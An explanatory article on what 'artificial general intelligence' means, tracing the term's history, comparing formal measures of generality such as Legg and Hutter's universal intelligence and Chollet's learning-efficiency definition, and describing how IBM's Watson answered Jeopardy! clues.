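# Narrow AI, General AI and Human-Like AI: What "AGI" Refers To

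## The three kinds of AI and where their names came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or planning a delivery route. In popular discussion, people often sort AI systems into three kinds: narrow systems, which do one job; general systems, which they tend to picture as one large shared computer that answers anyone's questions; and systems that imitate the human mind. The usual example of the shared computer is Watson, the IBM machine that won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

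"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) does not fit neatly into this scheme. The term could cover any machine with enough range, including a question-answering machine that is nothing like a person, or only a machine that works the way a human mind works. The people who introduced the term mostly meant range, but they measured range against human beings, and many of them also took the human mind as their model. The two ideas have therefore often appeared together and are easy to confuse.

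In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. As the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man defined AGI or said what evidence would settle the matter.

### The basic terms

The label "AI" gives very little information about what a machine can do. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) notes that people use it for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, programs that play Go, transcription software and systems that match photographs of faces. She regards grouping them together as part of a sales pitch. This variety explains why people wanted more specific terms.

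*Narrow AI* is a system competent at one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks. The classic example is IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. A narrow system can still be powerful. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), Legg, a co-founder of the lab, describes its protein program AlphaFold as very impactful and also "very, very narrow."

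*AGI* is a contested term for AI that is competent across a wide range of tasks, usually measured against human ability. GPT-6 Astra is the example people currently argue over. A closely related term is *human-level AI*, which means AI that matches human performance whether or not it works as humans do. Many writers use the two interchangeably, but "human level" doesn't specify which humans. Legg addresses this by distinguishing "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive things that people typically can, from "full AGI", which could do everything human minds have managed, including inventing new physics and composing great symphonies. In December 2025 he thought no system had reached even the minimal level. Models at the time were poor at learning a new skill over a long period, and they had trouble with visual puzzles such as judging which of two cars in a picture is really bigger when the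 smaller one is closer.

*Strong AI* is a different sort of term because it originally named a thesis rather than a kind of machine. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, which he rejected. He contrasted it with "weak AI", the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. Neither term, as he used it, refers to the range of tasks a program can do. Even if a program could do every task in an office, the question of whether it had a mind would remain open.

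Writers on *superintelligence* usually cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people (Bostrom, 1997). His definition doesn't specify how it is built, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Some machines, including Deep Blue and earlier ones, have outperformed the best humans in single fields, but none is generally agreed to do so in practically all of them.

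AGI, strong AI and superintelligence are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. One essay on a Marine Corps University website, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, treats them as names for a single thing. A reader who accepts this will wrongly conclude that a machine of ordinary human ability cannot be AGI, or that AGI must be conscious. George Musser's September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates how intelligent a system is from how general it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general, even though they could barely write a good paragraph.

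### The general aim, lost and recovered

The field began with general ambitions. In August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, by McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues, outlined a two-month study at Dartmouth College based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. The four researchers wanted machines to perform a broad range of tasks drawn from what humans can do, including using language, forming concepts, improving themselves and solving "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

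The agenda also included likeness to humans. The four asked how a set of hypothetical neurons might form concepts, and they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. One of them, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, was simulating networks of nerve cells to test theories in neurophysiology. Other items on the list, such as a theory of how to measure the size of a calculation, had nothing to do with the brain. Nobody in 1955 had to distinguish between a machine that does what people do and a machine built like a person, because no working system of either sort existed.

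Three years later, *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) introduced the General Problem Solver. The program compared its current situation with its goal, then looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. The method was supposed to work on any problem that a programmer could put into that form. In the title of a later paper, Newell and Simon also described it as a program that simulates human thought. The program therefore combined the aim of generality with a method drawn from human psychology, but it fell short of that aim. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell increasingly turned to the limits and inflexibilities that kept such programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

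Most researchers drew a more drastic lesson and turned to specific domains and special-purpose solutions. Pei Wang (2007) dates this turn in mainstream AI to the 1970s and 1980s in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates. In the *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel add another reason for caution, the failure of the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a large Japanese programme of the 1980s. They acknowledge that specialising brought rigorous theorems, hard experimental evidence and applications to real problems, but object that the specialised results never produced anything general. By their account, most AGI researchers believed that combining special-purpose systems could not produce a general one.

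Wang and Goertzel were campaigning for the general approach, and others who worked in AI at the time remember the period differently. In *Scientific American*'s *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin said that "AGI" was a pejorative that divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time. Many of the "narrow" goals, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence. Developments since 2012 have supported Bryson's view more than Wang and Goertzel would have expected. The large language models that people now propose as examples of AGI came out of mainstream machine learning, and developers first trained them to predict the next word, a task that looks very narrow.

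Interest in general-purpose AI revived between about 2004 and 2007. Wang records calls for such research from inside the mainstream, where anniversaries had prompted people to revisit the field's original goal, and from outside it, in a series of bold books. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traces the revival to frustration that had been building since the late 1990s. She told Scientific American that some researchers thought colleagues who trained computers to master single games had lost sight of the goal of a broadly capable, humanlike machine. This description again combines broad capability with likeness to humans.

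### How AGI got its name

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was in use before the revival, in a 1997 paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, was about arms races. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories or fully automated military production would make any standoff between equal powers unstable. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean machines that could run such production. They would match or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

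The earliest known definition of AGI, Gubrud's, uses the human brain as its measure, but a machine that resembles no human mind can still qualify if it can stand in for one nearly everywhere. Gubrud wrote that such systems might be modelled on the human brain but did not have to be, and that they did not have to be "conscious" either. He expected them to resemble people only roughly. This was a sensible criterion for a strategist, since a factory that needs no workers upsets the balance of power whatever goes on inside its computers.

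Hardly anyone in AI noticed the paper. The term that spread came from a search for a book title, which Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a 2011 blog post. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on powerful AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", was bound to cause offence, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel was less certain and thought the suggestion might have come from Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur on the email list. Wang preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order, but his version wasn't chosen. Goertzel has dated the book to 2005, Wang to 2006, and their joint bibliography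 to 2007.

The term "strong AI" was already available, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel had in mind. Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to it. First, the opposite of strong is weak, and calling existing systems weak seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built them. Deep Blue, for example, was strong at chess. Kurzweil avoided the insult by pairing "strong" with "narrow", but those words are not opposites. Second, Searle had already given the term another meaning. Goertzel paraphrases Searle's thesis a little loosely, as the idea that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as though it had one, but he is right that anyone who called a broadly capable program "strong AI" would seem to be making a claim about minds as well.

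Goertzel never loved the term "artificial general intelligence", and he has found fault with all three words. "Artificial" suggests an artifice, or tool, whereas he hoped to build agents. "General" is too strong, because every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others. The mathematician Marcus Hutter described a fully general intelligence on paper, but it would need infinite computing power. Nobody quite knows what "intelligence" means, and Legg and Hutter once collected more than 70 definitions. The doubt about "general" matters most for sorting real systems. If complete generality is out of reach, then generality comes in degrees, and Goertzel later proposed a formal measure of it, separate from the degree of a system's intelligence.

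The phrase had the advantage of being easy to understand, and it echoed a term from psychology. Psychologists have long observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the supposed common cause general intelligence, or the *g* factor. Some scientists dispute that it exists; the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no general intelligence, "artificial or natural". The borrowed term still tied AGI to a property that psychologists had measured only in people.

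A small research community then formed around the title. About 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006, an annual conference began in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. The researchers did not agree on a definition. According to Wang, they believed that intelligence should be studied as a whole, and many of them saw AGI as the original "AI", with "general" added to distinguish it from the specialised work that had come to be called AI.

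That loose arrangement suited a field of study, which is what Legg had meant to name. But people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive. Legg told Google DeepMind's interviewer that the name of a field had become the name of a category of artefacts, which, unlike a field, needs a definition. He wondered whether he should have given one at the start. That might not have helped much, since Gubrud had given one and Legg's group learned of it only years later.

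### Breadth and likeness

AGI researchers never settled how human-like their machines should be. Wang and Goertzel report that a key goal of many AGI projects is to build computer models of human intelligence. Hutter, whose work appears in the same volume and also counts as AGI research, aims at ideally rational behaviour and leaves out the messy details of the human mind.

An AI system can be broad without being human-like, or human-like without being broad. Deep Blue was neither. A psychologist's computer model of how people memorise a list of words is close to human but extremely narrow, because it succeeds only if it makes the same mistakes as people at the same speed. Gubrud's imagined war planner is broad and need not resemble a human. A complete working simulation of a human brain, if somebody built one, would be both broad and human-like. Sorting AI into narrow, general and human-like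 kinds hides this, because the first two labels describe how much a system can do and the third describes how much it resembles a human.

Two separate questions therefore apply to any system, real or imagined. The first is how wide a range of tasks it performs, and how well. The second is whether it resembles a human being and, if so, in what respect: brain structure, way of thinking, outward behaviour, particular mix of strengths and weaknesses, or having a mind.

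## Narrow and general: what breadth means and how it is measured

Almost everyone agrees that Deep Blue is narrow and that people, by comparison, are not. Systems in between are harder to classify, because "narrow" can refer to several shortcomings that don't always occur together. A system may do very few tasks. It may do many tasks, but all in one domain, such as board games. What it learns on one task may not help it with another. Or it may need new code from a programmer before it can take on a new task.

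### Testing four systems for narrowness

Deep Blue has all of these shortcomings. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still play well, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Other narrow systems are just as useless outside their own domains. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a self-driving car could not submit a legal chess move even with the board in view of its camera, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

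AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a less clear case. It learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. DeepMind used the same learning program for all three games but trained a separate neural network from scratch for each, so what it learned about chess did not carry over to Go. The games are also similar in that two players take turns and both can see the whole board. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) cite AlphaZero to argue that supposedly general methods still succeed by exploiting the structure of one family of tasks.

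AlphaFold is narrow even though it can predict the shapes of proteins that were not in its training data, because each new protein is another example of the same task. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute its accuracy to training and design choices tailored to that task.

A company could put a thousand narrow programs behind a single chat window. One would translate letters, one would play chess, one would fill in tax returns, and a dispatcher would pass each request to the right program. Nothing in the chess program would improve the tax program, and a request the company did not foresee would go unanswered until a programmer wrote a new program for it. A customer might still mistake this bundle for a general system.

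| System | Number of tasks | Variety of domains | Transfer between tasks | New task without new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | One | One | None | No |
| AlphaZero | Three | One (board games) | None between trained networks | Yes, for similar games whose rules it has |
| AlphaFold | One | One | None to unrelated tasks | No |
| Thousand-program bundle | A thousand | As many as the company likes | None | No |

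The number of tasks a system can do is the easiest measure to count and to inflate, since any company with enough programmers can raise it by bundling specialised programs. Specialised parts are not a fault in themselves, and Goldfeder and colleagues note that some modern AI models also route each query to a specialised subset of their internal settings. A bundle of programs shows that it is not general when it fails on requests that nobody planned for.

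Whether that failure matters depends on the machine's purpose. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet accepts skill at a task as a good measure of success if that task, exactly as specified, is all anyone wants done. A tax office loses nothing by buying a program that only processes tax returns. Transfer matters when the owner wants to use the machine for something else, as IBM did when it moved Watson from quiz questions to medicine.

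### Four readings of "general"

People who agree that a system should be general may still disagree about what it must be able to do. Wang distinguishes four meanings of "general".

In the most literal sense, a general system is one that can solve all problems. According to Wang, no AGI research has ever aimed at this, and the definition survives because critics use it to attack the field. He and Goertzel rejected this definition in 2007. They wanted a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". Under this definition, generality depends on what a system can learn.

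A more modest reading requires a system to solve all the problems that humans can. This is the most widely accepted of the four, and Wang associates it with people who regard large language models as the right path to AGI. Legg's "minimal AGI" also fits this reading. Critics object that it takes human abilities as the standard and looks only at outward behaviour. Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why humans should be the standard, and write that apes, though bad at spelling, presumably have general intelligence as well.

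For Hutter and others who work on the mathematical theory, a general system can solve all computable problems, meaning those that some computer program could solve in principle. This definition is exact, but critics usually object that it is unrealistic, because the ideal system that satisfies it cannot run on any computer.

Wang's own project, a reasoning system called NARS, fits a fourth reading, on which a general system can *try* to solve any problem that it can express in its internal language. It does what it can with the knowledge and time available, and may well fail. Wang claims that cognitive science supports this reading, but he reports complaints that nobody has fully formalised it and that it is counterintuitive, since the resulting system need not behave like a person or have a person's abilities. The reading also sets no minimum standard, so a program that attempted everything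 and failed at nearly everything would count as general.

The thousand-program bundle shows why the choice matters. With enough additional programs, it might come close to solving every problem that humans can now solve, but it still could not attempt a problem for which it had no program.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the idea of solving computable problems into an equation. They began by looking for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

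To make this precise, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and earns a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. In their view, any game, puzzle or test seems to fit this format.

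An agent's universal intelligence is then a weighted sum of how well it does in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **π** is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- **μ** is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
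- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
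- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth.
- **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and no one can spread equal weight over an infinite list. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

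Deep Blue gets a very low score despite playing chess extremely well, because chess is complex enough to have a tiny weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. This program would play chess very badly, but it would pick up simple regularities in almost any environment, so it scores higher than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter do not know how a human would score. Much of the brain specialises in processing information from human sense organs, so they suggest that some learning algorithms might do comparatively well.

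Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Showing that a program is the shortest that produces a given description requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will keep running, and there is no general method for telling whether they will eventually produce the description or run forever.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, the fully general intelligence that Hutter had already described in theory. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it requires K, and even if K were available, the calculation would take far too long. Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that considers only programs below a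 certain length and running time.

Legg and Hutter distinguish a definition from a test and regard their formula as a definition. They suggest that a test could sample environments by generating random programs and use a computable measure of complexity that includes running time. Legg and Veness set out to build a practical test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

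The definition itself has also drawn objections. An environment's complexity depends partly on the choice of reference computer, so a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter admit they have no elegant solution, although they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. This objection is fundamental because the weights determine the ranking. An agent that excelled in very simple toy worlds but failed in a hospital or a law court could outscore one with the opposite profile.

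### Intelligence as efficient learning

In Legg and Hutter's definition, it makes no difference how an agent earns its rewards. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Many people feel that such a machine would have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care whether a system uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. By that standard, the only problem with the thousand-program bundle is that it covers very little of E.

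Chollet thinks that how a system came by its skill is the most important thing about it. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he makes it relative to four things:

- **Scope** is the range of tasks under consideration.
- **Priors** are what the system knows before it starts, whether from evolution or from its programmers.
- **Experience** is the data or practice that it gets.
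- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the new situations differ from those it has already met.

Suppose two programs learn to play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after fifty hands and the other after fifty million. If neither had any built-in knowledge of the game, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can raise a program's skill as much as they like by writing in their own knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. People are misled because they are used to judging other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other things. A chess program may have no such abilities, and Chollet attributes the intelligence it displays to the engineers who wrote it.

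Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalise at all, because no position can be new to it. A program that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen before shows *local* generalisation, since it handles new examples of a known task. AlphaFold's success with unfamiliar proteins is also local generalisation. *Broad* generalisation means coping with situations the designers did not foresee, across a whole category of related tasks. A household robot that could make a cup of coffee in any kitchen would show it. *Extreme* generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks that make up human life, and he accepts that this is general "only in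 a limited sense".

By this standard, the bundle has almost no intelligence, however many programs the company adds, because the programmers do all the learning. AlphaZero does better because it acquires its own skill, but it needs a huge number of practice games. Large language models are harder to assess. Before they start a new task, they have already trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Chollet counts that text as experience. A good answer is therefore weak evidence of intelligence if the training data contained something very similar.

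To keep such advantages out of the comparison, Chollet proposed testing machines and people on puzzles that require only the knowledge infants seem to have, such as the idea that objects persist and a sense of small numbers. His ARC-AGI benchmarks follow this plan. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that these benchmarks may measure aptitude for one type of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. That is mainly a criticism of the test, and other tests could be built on the same definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) criticises the definition itself. It doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

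Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations but can't yet do much. An employer would choose the adult, but the child might well count as more intelligent under Chollet's definition. The same choice arises with machines, because a system may already do a wide range of tasks without being quick to learn others.

### Separating breadth from level

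Universal intelligence combines breadth and performance in a single number, so a middling score doesn't show whether an agent is fairly good at everything or superb at a few things. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure the two separately. They call an agent fully general if it can solve every problem up to some level of difficulty, whatever the subject. That level may be low, so a simple assistant that did a wide range of easy jobs and no hard ones would be very general but not very capable.

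Their calculation requires a measure of difficulty, *h*, for each problem. The function ψ(h) is the share of problems of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Four further quantities follow from it:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve of success against difficulty.
- Moment: M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, which is larger when more of the successes are on hard problems.
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²).
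- Generality: Γ = 1/S.

If an agent solves every problem up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Failing easy problems while solving hard ones increases the spread and reduces generality.

An invented example shows how this works. A test has 16 questions on four subjects: chess, arithmetic, law and cooking. Each subject has one question at each of four difficulty levels, and each level is one unit wide. A specialist answers every question on chess and arithmetic and none on law or cooking. An all-rounder answers all four questions at the easiest level, three at the next, one at the third and none at the hardest.

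| | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (average difficulty 0.5) | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Level 2 (average difficulty 1.5) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Level 3 (average difficulty 2.5) | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Level 4 (average difficulty 3.5) | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Capability, Ψ | 2 | 2 |
| Moment, M | 4 | 2.25 |
| Spread, S | √(8 − 4) = 2 | √(4.5 − 4) ≈ 0.71 |
| Generality, Γ | 0.5 | about 1.41 |

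The moment is the share of questions solved at each level times that level's average difficulty, summed over all levels. For the all-rounder, this is 1 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 2.25. The two systems have the same average score and the same capability, but the all-rounder is nearly three times as general.

How evenly an agent scores across tasks can be a misleading measure of its generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first scores similarly on every task, while the second fails two of them completely, so the first looks more general. The results on individual problems reverse that impression, because the first agent fails every problem in one subject area, including the easy ones, while the second is reliable on easy problems and gets worse as they become harder.

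The researchers also applied the measure to real results. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue series of letters. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They could solve difficult series of the type they were designed for but missed easy series that followed other patterns. In a different test, simple learning programs were about as capable as the people and more general. Among 496 people who solved maze puzzles, capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

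The result depends heavily on how one measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species, and tried two measures of how hard each flower was to classify. The most general program under one measure was not the most general under the other. The choice of problems is just as important. Deep Blue would score as highly general on a test containing only chess problems. The metric shows how evenly a system covers a set of tasks, but someone still has to choose the tasks. The same is true of the *Levels of AGI* scheme, which Legg helped to write and which also rates generality separately from performance.

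### Whether any intelligence is general

All of these measures assume that general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, denied this on a podcast in December 2025. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He gave the example of chess, which humans play worse than computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

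Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation, and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed than LeCun by human chess, because people had evolved to hunt and gather and still invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

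Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues answered this argument in their February 2026 paper. They say that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. This is a good reply, because being roughly a Turing machine isn't enough to make a system general. An ordinary laptop is also roughly a Turing machine, but a laptop that runs only a chess program is not a general intelligence. Generality depends on how much a system can learn with the resources it has.

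The paper also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem has equal weight. Prediction provides a simple illustration. Most people who see the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 expect a 1 next, but half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with a 0. Averaged over all of them, someone who spots the pattern therefore does no better than someone who tosses a coin.

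This does not rule out general intelligence in the world as it is, where patterns often continue. Legg and Hutter had already replied in 2007 that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Chollet similarly argues that the tasks that arise in our universe are not an even sample of all possible problems. But he also concludes from the theorem that a learner has to make assumptions, and that assumptions which help with some problems will hinder it with others.

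Goldfeder and colleagues have another argument that doesn't depend on giving every problem equal weight. A system with a fixed supply of energy can devote more of it to each task if it has fewer tasks to learn. They therefore expect a specialist in protein folding to beat a machine that also folds laundry. This is plausible for unrelated tasks, but they acknowledge that learning tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. AlphaFold's success shows what a specialist can achieve, but not that a broad system must do badly or that breadth is an illusion.

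Strong evidence suggests that human intelligence is specialised. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, struggle in three and are effectively helpless in four. Chollet compares the mind to the human body, which evolved for the African savanna and can also climb Everest and swim across lakes, but would not survive on Venus.

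LeCun and Chollet agree on most of these facts but draw different conclusions. Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues call limited generality a contradiction in terms and want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they would measure by how fast a system learns new tasks. But they also care about the range of tasks it can learn, which is what Chollet and many AGI researchers mean by generality. Much of this dispute is about the word "general", and the practical disagreement is over whether to build one broad system or many specialists.

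Chilson and Schwitzgebel also define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they argue that no single scale can capture it, even if generality comes in degrees. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. One reasonable formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might give a very different score. Their argument applies to Legg and Hutter's weights and, in a milder form, to the choice of tasks and difficulties in the generality metric.

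Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure, so not all comparisons of breadth are arbitrary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued similarly in *Nature* in 2026. They said that people can recognise clear cases without exact boundaries, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

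The four then applied this reasoning to large language models and concluded, in the words of Erika Johnson of their university, that "by reasonable standards" these models already constitute AGI. They inferred general intelligence from what the models can do, as people do when judging one another. LeCun looks instead at how the models learn, and maintains in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that current language models are not intelligent. In his view, a system shows intelligence only by solving new problems without prior training, not through the knowledge and skills it has accumulated.

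## IBM's Watson: how it worked and how it has been classified

Watson is harder to classify than Deep Blue, which played chess, a game with a few exact rules, and which nobody calls general. Watson also played a single game, Jeopardy!, but the clues could be about opera, chemistry or the border of Florida, and IBM later offered products called Watson to hospitals and banks. People have therefore used Watson both as an example of narrow AI and as an illustration of what a general machine would be like.

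On *Jeopardy!*, three contestants compete to answer clues. A wrong answer costs money, so players must judge how likely an answer is to be right as well as find it, and a good player has about three seconds to do both. In early 2007, IBM began building a machine, Watson, to play the game. The company wanted a challenge as famous as Deep Blue's that would also be useful to businesses, which keep much of their knowledge in ordinary written documents. David Ferrucci led the project, and *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest technical description.

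### One clue from start to finish

DeepQA, the software behind Watson, combined more than 100 techniques for analysing language, proposing answers and weighing evidence, and no single technique determined the answer. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate part of the process with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon.

Watson had no internet connection during play, and most of its knowledge was in place before the game. The team loaded it with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, literary works and databases of facts. A program then enlarged this collection by fetching related web pages, cutting them into self-contained passages and keeping the most informative ones.

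Watson first analyses a clue's grammar. It looks for a word that indicates what type of thing the answer is, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. The Nixon clue has only "He", so Watson has to infer the type from the rest of the sentence. Watson also looks for relations between things, such as the pardon in the Nixon clue, and it can break a complicated clue into parts. For example, the answer to one clue was the most northerly of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. Solving it means finding the four countries (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then determining which is farthest north.

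Watson then turns the clue into queries for several search engines and databases. It extracts several hundred candidate answers from the results, such as document titles, names in a passage or database entries. Collecting too many candidates is better than collecting too few, because later steps cannot recover an answer that the search missed. The team tuned this stage until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues.

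Several hundred candidates are too many to examine closely, so Watson runs quick checks, such as whether a candidate seems to be the right type of thing. About 100 candidates pass. For each of these, Watson searches its library again, adding the candidate's name to the query. The search for Nixon turns up the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

More than 50 programs then score how well the evidence supports each candidate. One counts the words shared by the clue and the passage, giving extra weight to rare words. Another measures the longest matching stretches of text, such as the date. Neither can distinguish Nixon from Ford, because both names appear in the same sentence. A third program compares the logical structure of the clue and the passage. It identifies Nixon as the person who received the pardon, as the clue requires, and gives Ford a lower score.

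Other scorers check dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a scorer that compares dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest border, simple search favoured Bolivia, because newspapers had often reported on its border dispute with Chile. Watson chose Argentina because evidence from geography and from more reliable sources outweighed the newspaper reports.

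Finally, Watson merges candidates that name the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and a statistical model combines all the scores into a ranking. The model has learned from thousands of old clues with known answers how much weight to give each scorer, and the weights may differ between a factual question and a word puzzle. The model also estimates the probability that the top answer is correct, and Watson uses this estimate and the state of the game to decide whether to press the buzzer.

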